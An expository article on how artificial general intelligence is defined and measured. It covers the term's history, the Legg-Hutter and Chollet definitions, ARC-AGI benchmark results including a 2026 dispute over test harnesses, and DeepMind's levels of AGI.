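# What counts as artificial general intelligence: definitions, tests and milestones

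## What the term means and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad ability at roughly the level of a person, or better. People who use the term mostly have in mind software that could draft a contract and then debug a computer program, without anyone rebuilding it in between. *AGI*, a short overview by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the common definition as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR adds that definitions vary between sources.

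The variation matters because several companies have made building AGI their stated aim, forecasters put dates on it, and some researchers treat its arrival as the point at which extreme risks begin. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that experts disagree about whether AGI is decades away or already here. Some of that disagreement is about machines, but a good deal of it is about what the speakers mean by the term.

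### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried about what would happen once military production could run without people. He thought people had limited arms-building during the Cold War because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into wars. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and draw conclusions from it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples ranged from managing a mine to planning a battle.

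Hardly anyone took up Gubrud's phrase. A few years later Shane Legg, an AI researcher who went on to co-found DeepMind, came up with it independently. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", which Goertzel did not much love but preferred to the alternatives, and he began to use it widely. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001. The two accounts also disagree about the year of the book (2005 or 2007).

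Goertzel and Pennachin's book defined the term quite differently from Gubrud. Its definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve new ones that the system did not know about when it was built. Gubrud cared about which jobs a machine could take over, so a machine with no self-understanding could meet his standard if it could do those jobs. The term therefore had two rather different meanings before most computer scientists had heard of it.

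### Terms that sit close to it

Artificial general intelligence is meant to contrast with narrow AI, which is competent only in the tasks or domain its makers built it for. A narrow system can still be highly capable. *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that proposed "levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates two narrow systems, placing the chess computer Deep Blue at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, above every human. It classes the ChatGPT of 2023 as general, but only equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better on most tasks.

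"Strong AI" is more confusing because it has two meanings. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil used it to mean roughly what Goertzel means by AGI. In philosophy it names a thesis that John Searle described in 1980, that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. This thesis is about what goes on inside the machine, so one could accept that a system is an AGI while denying that it understands anything in Searle's sense. Goertzel avoids the phrase partly because of this ambiguity and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to people who had built very good chess programs.

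"Human-level AI" is nearly a synonym for AGI. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, describes it as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, explains why the term misleads by suggesting a machine whose abilities all match people's. If a machine's skills improve at different rates, the others will be far above the human level by the time the slowest reaches it, as arithmetic has been for a long time. Researchers now use "jaggedness" to describe this kind of profile, far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

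Transformative AI is a different sort of concept because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation Open Philanthropy funded work on AI risk, used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the passage that jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* reproduces, he deliberately leaves room for systems that lack many human abilities. An AI that was excellent at research but very bad at conversation might transform the world without being an AGI. The definition also excludes an AGI that nobody uses.

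Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves the word for machines that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids "AGI" as too "religious" and "sci-fi", according to jasmi.news, and prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". The second phrase shows which abilities he cares about most. Anyone who uses a different label still has to make the decisions that follow.

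### The choices behind every definition

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions of AGI into four families, based on the number of tasks a system can do, how well it carries learning from one task to another, a list of capabilities, or a single mechanism behind those capabilities. It concludes that no family is operationally satisfactory by itself. Operationalising a definition means turning it into a procedure whose outcome competent observers would agree on, which requires settling several questions that the phrase "as capable as a human" leaves open.

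A definition has to settle whether it concerns what a system can do or how it does it. Most authors now choose the former, which is why consciousness seldom appears. Gubrud's systems did not have to be "conscious", since all that mattered was whether they could replace human brains at work. Morris and colleagues add that scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could tell whether a system met a definition that required it. Neither reason implies that machines cannot be conscious. The drawback of a pure capability definition is that it treats a system that works out an answer the same as one that has memorised it, unless the tests are good enough to distinguish them. Morris and colleagues allow that research into the inner workings of models may one day make process-based measures possible.

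A definition also has to settle which tasks count. OpenAI's charter limits them to "economically valuable work". Many researchers limit them to cognitive tasks, and whether to include physical skill is still disputed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that any such limit gives up the claim to be general. That seems right as a point about the word, but people would not meet a definition without limits either. The more practical worry is who sets the limits. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the familiar "matches or exceeds humans" formula because "the task set is chosen by the party making the claim", who can also enlarge or shrink it afterwards. A sceptic can also change the task set to deny the claim.

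A definition has to settle how many of the tasks the system must manage. Authors treat "most", "the vast majority", "pretty much any" and "every" as nearly equivalent. "Every" is probably too strict. AI Impacts gives the example of waiters. If a few diners simply prefer a human, machines will never compete for all of that job, even though the exception makes no difference to anything that matters. "Most" is too loose, because tasks do not come in natural units, and writing an annual report could count as one task or fifty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's wording, which doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

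A definition also has to set a standard of performance. Morris and colleagues offer a scale on which "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th and "Superhuman" better than everyone. They insist on a threshold because a system that attempts any task but is not reliably correct isn't much use. Some cases remain awkward even with percentiles. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every human hairdresser with haircuts that are far cheaper but slightly below the human level in quality.

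Percentiles of whom? Here the published answers differ more than they appear to:

| Source | People for comparison |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Adults who already have the skill in question |
| Burnell and colleagues | A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Well-educated individuals |

Most adults know no Polish, so a machine that translates it poorly easily beats the median adult but may still do worse than nearly every Polish speaker. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), the last entry in the table, explicitly refers to abilities that an educated individual often has, not the pooled knowledge of all such people. Looser discussions of AGI often switch between these two standards, though no human meets the pooled one.

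*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot be the basis of a theory, because there is no canonical set of tasks, no agreed way of adding abilities together and no fixed budget of resources, and because people fail at many things that are trivial for machines. This is a fair point about mathematical definitions, but it has less force against someone who specifies the sample of people, the tasks and the conditions and then reports how a machine did. It does rule out treating "human level" as a fixed mark that exists before anyone has made those decisions.

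Many definitions of AGI do not mention autonomy, which Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Under those definitions, it is unclear whether a system qualifies if it does excellent work only when a skilled person breaks the job into steps and catches the errors. OpenAI's definition does require "highly autonomous" systems, and Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale from performance and generality.

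Cost and speed raise a similar problem. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces one person's work for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level", and answers that it depends on one's purpose. For questions about wages and economic growth, the machine must be able to do the job at a human price. For questions about how people would react to it, or whether it might do harm, it may be enough that the machine exists. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both get it right.

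Finally, a definition has to settle what must have happened before a system counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues require a demonstration that the system can do the tasks, but not that anyone use it, because law, custom or caution might delay a capable system's use for years. A stricter definition could require actual use, while a looser one could require only that such a system be feasible, even if no one had built it. Definitions of all three kinds use the words "potential" and "capable of", so readers may need to check which requirement is meant.

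Together, these choices determine whether a system counts as AGI, so people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it qualifies. Suppose a laboratory has a system that equals the median skilled adult at most office tasks and can learn new ones, but needs a person to check on it every hour and costs more than an employee. It would be a "Competent AGI" under Morris and colleagues' definition. It would fail OpenAI's definition because it isn't autonomous enough and because it only equals people, while the charter says "outperform". It would be further still from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in surveys of AI researchers, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

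### What a milestone can show

An AGI milestone is an observable event that someone proposes as a step toward AGI, a sign of it or a result of it. People who propose milestones do not always specify which of the three they mean.

- A necessary condition is one that any AGI must meet, so failure rules a system out. Example: learning the rules of an unfamiliar card game, if one holds that AGI must be able to learn.
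- A sufficient condition settles the question in the system's favour. Example: matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, for anyone who adopts the "Competent" level as the definition.
- Evidence makes it more likely that a system is an AGI, or close to one, without deciding the matter. Example: a high score on a set of reasoning puzzles that the developers have never seen.
- A consequence is something that AGI would bring about if people used it. Example: growth of 10% a year in world GDP.

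The most common mistake is to treat a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Morris and colleagues make this point about five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed, including understanding a novel and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Success at all five might only show that a system can do those five things, even though failure at some of them may well show that it is not an AGI.

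Economic effects are an unreliable sign of AGI. A capable system may not raise GDP if regulators block it or customers don't adopt it, and a company could conceivably make $100 billion in profit, another threshold that METR mentions, from products well short of AGI. The role of a milestone also depends on how AGI is defined. Rapid growth is a consequence of AGI if the definition is based on cognitive ability, but part of the definition if it is based on economic effect.

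### Some words for measurement

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare systems with each other or with people. Comparing a system with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the people and the system the same instructions, answer format and access to tools, then calculating the share of the human sample that the system outperforms. That share would be hard to interpret if the system had a search engine and the people did not.

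Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Contamination, where questions from a public reasoning test appear in a model's training data, reduces validity because the score then at least partly reflects memory. If a test uses only multiple choice, a high score may also reflect skill with that format. Burnell and colleagues recommend private questions, several formats for each ability and an independent audit.

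A language model on its own only produces output. During a test, software called a harness feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions, and the same model can score very differently in different harnesses. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since developers often do not disclose its parts and people will use the whole system anyway. They admit that this makes the intelligence attributed to a model depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. When two laboratories report scores from different harnesses, some of the gap may come from the harnesses rather than the models.

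A benchmark reaches saturation when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. If one system answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 98, a second run might reverse their order, because these systems can answer the same question differently on each attempt. Researchers then need a harder test to compare them. The old test still shows that both systems can do the tasks it contains, but how much that matters depends on its construct validity.

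## Intelligence as the ability to learn and reach goals in unfamiliar settings

Two influential definitions are based on how an agent copes with settings that are new to it, whereas a definition that compares machines with people has to specify which tasks count. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed measuring how well an agent reaches its goals across every environment a computer could simulate. François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC-AGI tests, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid depending on human culture or tasks, which Chollet thinks is impossible.

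### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts by informally defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent chooses actions, and its environment responds to each one with an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In the paper's simplest example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but if they are biased, a player who notices will do better. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

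The score has to combine an agent's results in infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1. Nobody can give infinitely many environments equal weight, so they give more weight to the simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all the environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

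The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits all four numbers but makes the next one 58, which would be marked wrong on an IQ test. They want their measure to favour agents that reason in the way IQ tests reward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, there is much less reason to choose these particular weights.

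Suppose the formula covered only three environments, A, B and C, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that earns 1 in A and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.6 in each environment scores 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525, so it ranks slightly higher even though it does worse in A.

Deep Blue does badly for the same reason. It earns a high reward at chess, but it can't do anything else, and chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic program that records how much reward each action has earned after each observation and usually repeats the best one. That program would play chess badly, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it would learn simple regularities in a great many environments. They are less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing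 information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind us on this measure.

### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the programming language or, formally, on the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator can always be added to the front of the program. Mathematicians usually ignore this constant, which hardly matters for long programs, but it can matter a good deal here because each bit halves or doubles a weight.

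In the example, suppose the specialist learns to earn 0.2 in B. It now scores 0.55 and overtakes the generalist. Then suppose that another reference machine makes C the simplest environment, with K = 1, and A the most complex, with K = 3:

| Agent | Reward in A, B, C | Score if A is simplest | Score if C is simplest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Improved specialist | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.55 | 0.175 |
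| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The generalist ranks highest again, though no agent has changed its behaviour. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided the reference machine was simple.

The problem is worse than that, at least in theory. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. They prove that any computable strategy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen strategy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. On a reference machine where this environment has a very short program, its weight dominates the sum. They also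 show that AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another machine where other agents score close to 1.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective. They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, which is a reasonable reply to anyone who takes the result to mean that a do-nothing program might be intelligent. But there is no agreed test of which machines are natural, and the one serious attempt they describe failed. The theorem doesn't determine how much the ranking of real systems would change between two ordinary programming languages. Somebody still has to choose the machine, and that choice affects how much each task counts, though less visibly than choosing the tasks directly.

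### Turning the formula into a test

Nobody can compute an agent's exact score, even after choosing a reference machine, because the score depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever finish. Finding a short program that describes an environment therefore only shows that K is no larger than that program's length.

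Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without significant regularities, although no finite set of tests can check for every regularity. This seems a fair defence of the concept. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. They would replace K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. Legg later worked on such a test with Joel Veness, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011).

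Randomly generated environments make poor tests of intelligence, however, because an environment might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) therefore require environments to distinguish between better and worse agents, react immediately to what the agent does, and have balanced rewards so that it makes sense to average them. They also give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does.

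Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's "anytime intelligence test" adjusts its difficulty to the agent, as some computerised exams do. An examiner can stop it at any moment and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They wanted it to work for people, animals and machines of any speed, and it uses rewards because one cannot explain a task in words to an ape or a simple program. They describe four versions, which differ in whether the agent's speed counts and whether the examiner can stop early. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) developed the idea into a prototype for comparing people with algorithms.

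### Chollet's definition: learning with little practice

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by its results, however it achieves them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. If such a machine did well across a wide range of environments, Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent, but Chollet would not, because whoever built the table had already worked out the responses.

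Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by programming in the solution, as chess programmers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players at a version restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. Chollet thinks a person who became that good at Dota 2 would have shown general abilities along the way, whereas the system could become that good without them.

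He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and this efficiency is relative to several things:

- The scope is the range of tasks under consideration.
- Priors are the knowledge that the system starts with, whether evolution or a programmer put it there.
- Experience is the practice or data that the system uses to learn the skill.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the tasks differ from what the system, or its developers, have already met.

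Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. If a programmer had built the winning strategy into the first program, we could infer very little about its intelligence from how quickly it reached that standard.

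Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learners to some extent, because an agent that learns slowly misses early rewards. Unlike Chollet's definition, it does not adjust for knowledge the agent had before the test began. That adjustment is difficult in practice, because it is hard to say how much relevant experience a language model's training data or a human childhood contains.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that fast learning is a sign of intelligence, but not that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that Chollet's definition leaves open whether a system must set its own goals or only learn well when given a task. A system that learns very well but never starts anything unprompted could qualify under the second reading but not the first.

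ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, has turned his account into a definition of AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

### The ARC-AGI tests

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, contains a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to move each object until it hits a wall. The solver must infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. The tasks were designed to require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that people and machines could be compared more fairly.

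The tasks look easy, but in 2024 LeGris and colleagues found that people recruited online solved an average of about 64% of those in the public evaluation set. AI systems did much worse until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a semi-private set, or 87.5% with far more computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with the same format and harder rules. Its designers kept tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and the best models at first solved only a few per cent. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

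ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are, and what counts as winning. ARC Prize says this tests exploration, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning. Each game has several levels, and what a player learns on the early ones helps on the later ones.

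Scoring depends on how many actions a player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a level as the number of human actions divided by the number of AI actions, squared. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% on that level and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An AI gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels carry more weight. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

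People solved all 135 of the original environments, but an average person would not necessarily score 100%. At launch, The Decoder reported that the baseline for each environment was the second-best of ten first-time players. Most people are less efficient than that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says that people reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate unless he means completion rather than efficiency.

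Official scores rose very quickly:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | OpenAI | 62.7% |

Gemini had the best score at launch in March, and Astra's score is from September. When GPT-5.6 Sol came out, Alberto extrapolated that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, which looked bold when the score was 7.8%.

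It is less clear how much of the rise comes from better learning in general. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the actual tasks. Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, offers a partial check. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one fairly conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

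This is only one small private benchmark, but it raises Chollet's original worry in a new form. Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising them, but a developer can still give the model a great deal of practice at the same kind of game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly objects that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles.

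### GPT-6 Astra and the harness dispute

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on its "Provider Adapter" harness. The difference is mostly about memory. In the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the adapter replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction, so the model can keep using what it has learned.

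The dispute began before Astra, in July 2026, when OpenAI complained that the official harness had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

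ARC Prize had kept its harness plain because software written for a particular game can contain much of the solution. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score largely reflected the intelligence of the person who built the harness.

Chollet accepted that OpenAI's settings were different. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark but considers general settings available to every customer fair. He admitted that comparisons become harder when each company uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

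Astra's results show how much the choice matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize found that, on the combinations of game and reasoning level that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and were about 3.7 times faster.

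Much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, notes that the two scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the increase is from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still very large. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol isn't comparable with the 99.9% either, because Sol was tested on the public games and Astra on the semi-private ones. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting 99.9% and 62.7% for Astra.

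Astra's score on the standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. Its score with the Provider Adapter seems better for judging whether a system can learn these games as efficiently as a person. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, and nobody would test them by wiping that memory each turn. The adapter also doesn't appear to contain any knowledge of the games. However, ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness, so by that standard Astra still has to show that it can.

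In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and defines the baseline as the median number of actions among those who finished a level. That is easier to beat than the second-best of ten, the baseline The Decoder described in March. The result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they won. Astra tended to work out the mechanics, write them down in its own compact notation and then play efficiently.

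ARC Prize said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be proof of AGI, and it maintained that position in September. The benchmark's games are deterministic and have closed-ended rules and goals, unlike the real world. ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation and says it is looking at ways to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems). ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers "any skill a human can" acquire, and ARC-AGI-3 samples a small part of that range.

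The benchmark also measures efficiency more narrowly than Chollet's definition does. It counts the actions a model takes inside a game but leaves out what the model learned in training, which the definition includes. Astra has therefore matched people in how few moves it needs to learn a new game, but how much earlier experience it needed to reach that level is still an open question. People also bring years of experience to the test, so a fair comparison that includes earlier experience would be hard to make.

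### The objection that no intelligence is general

Some researchers think AGI is a confused goal because general intelligence does not exist, in people or anything else. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general because we cannot easily imagine the problems we cannot solve. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik also denies that general intelligence exists. She thinks there are various cognitive abilities that trade off against each other, and that exploring the world, as children do, conflicts with exploiting what one already knows.

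Chollet makes the most detailed case that human intelligence is specialised, although he runs tests with "AGI" in their name. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule when experimenters ask for the longest route instead. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, find it much harder in three and are effectively helpless in four. Chollet compares the mind with the body, since the abilities of both are broad but still specialised. A fit person can climb mountains, swim and play basketball, none of which drove human evolution, but would not survive long on Venus or in most of the rest of the universe.

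A mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, supports the same view. Any two problem-solving methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he calls the brain general because, like a Turing machine, it could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

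The distinction between general and universal is useful, but Hassabis's argument from Turing machines is weaker. An old laptop can also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, but few people would call it generally intelligent for that reason. The more relevant measure is how much a system can learn with the time and data it has. Hassabis has better evidence for this in the range of things people have learned to do, including inventing chess and building aircraft.

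Legg and Hutter had pointed out much earlier that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight all environments equally. Most conceivable problems have no structure to learn from, so there is little reason to care how a system does on them. This answers the theorem but leaves their measure dependent on the weights, and Leike and Hutter's result shows that choosing the right weights can make almost anything look intelligent.

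Gopnik's trade-offs are a good objection to a perfect general intelligence, but AGI as most people define it only has to be as good as a person at a wide range of things, and people face the same trade-offs. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 per turn, and another that explores for 80 turns at 0.2 per turn before finding a way to earn 1. After 100 turns, the first has 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns, the second leads by 936 to 900. Neither strategy is better for every length of game, so no agent could be ideal for both short and long games.

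In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar states the objection formally. He argues that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until one specifies a family of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance and a limit on resources. A family that includes every problem includes some that no algorithm can solve, and if the family is narrow enough for a system to solve everything in it, whether that system counts as an AGI depends mostly on which tasks were chosen. Chollet similarly calls it unsound to pursue AGI in an absolute sense, but he thinks we can still aim for a machine with abilities as broad as ours.

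That seems the right response to LeCun as well. His objection is a good reason not to call human intelligence universal, and perhaps a reason to dislike the word "general", but it doesn't make that aim confused.

Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI, which is more troubling for anyone who runs such a test. How much this matters depends on the kind of change. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can lower the average by at most 0.01, which only affects a system that was already near the threshold. Altering every task slightly could lower the average much further. Opus 5's trouble with the less familiar combination of rules in Witness may be a mild case of this, and a tester who used only the familiar games would not have found it.

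## Matching the range of human cognitive abilities

One way to test for general intelligence is to list what people can do with their minds and check whether a machine can do the same. Google DeepMind published a scheme of this kind in 2023 and a more detailed one in 2026. Between the two, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which gives each system a score from 0% to 100%. All three schemes require breadth as well as skill, but they differ on how far a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

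### The Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

- Judge a system by its capabilities, not by the processes behind them.
- Require both generality and performance.
- Count cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones (a disputed choice).
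- Ask what a system could do, not whether anyone has deployed it.
- Test it on tasks that people value in real life.
- Describe a path with several stages instead of a single endpoint.

Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. Morris and colleagues use the term to include learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and working out what other people believe. They consider the ability to learn essential because developers cannot prepare a system for every use. They also propose testing systems on real-life tasks, but open-ended work is much harder to mark than a multiple-choice test.

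The idea of stages comes from self-driving cars, where agreed levels of automation made it easier to discuss policy and progress. Morris and colleagues set out their own levels in a grid of performance against generality:

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
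| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

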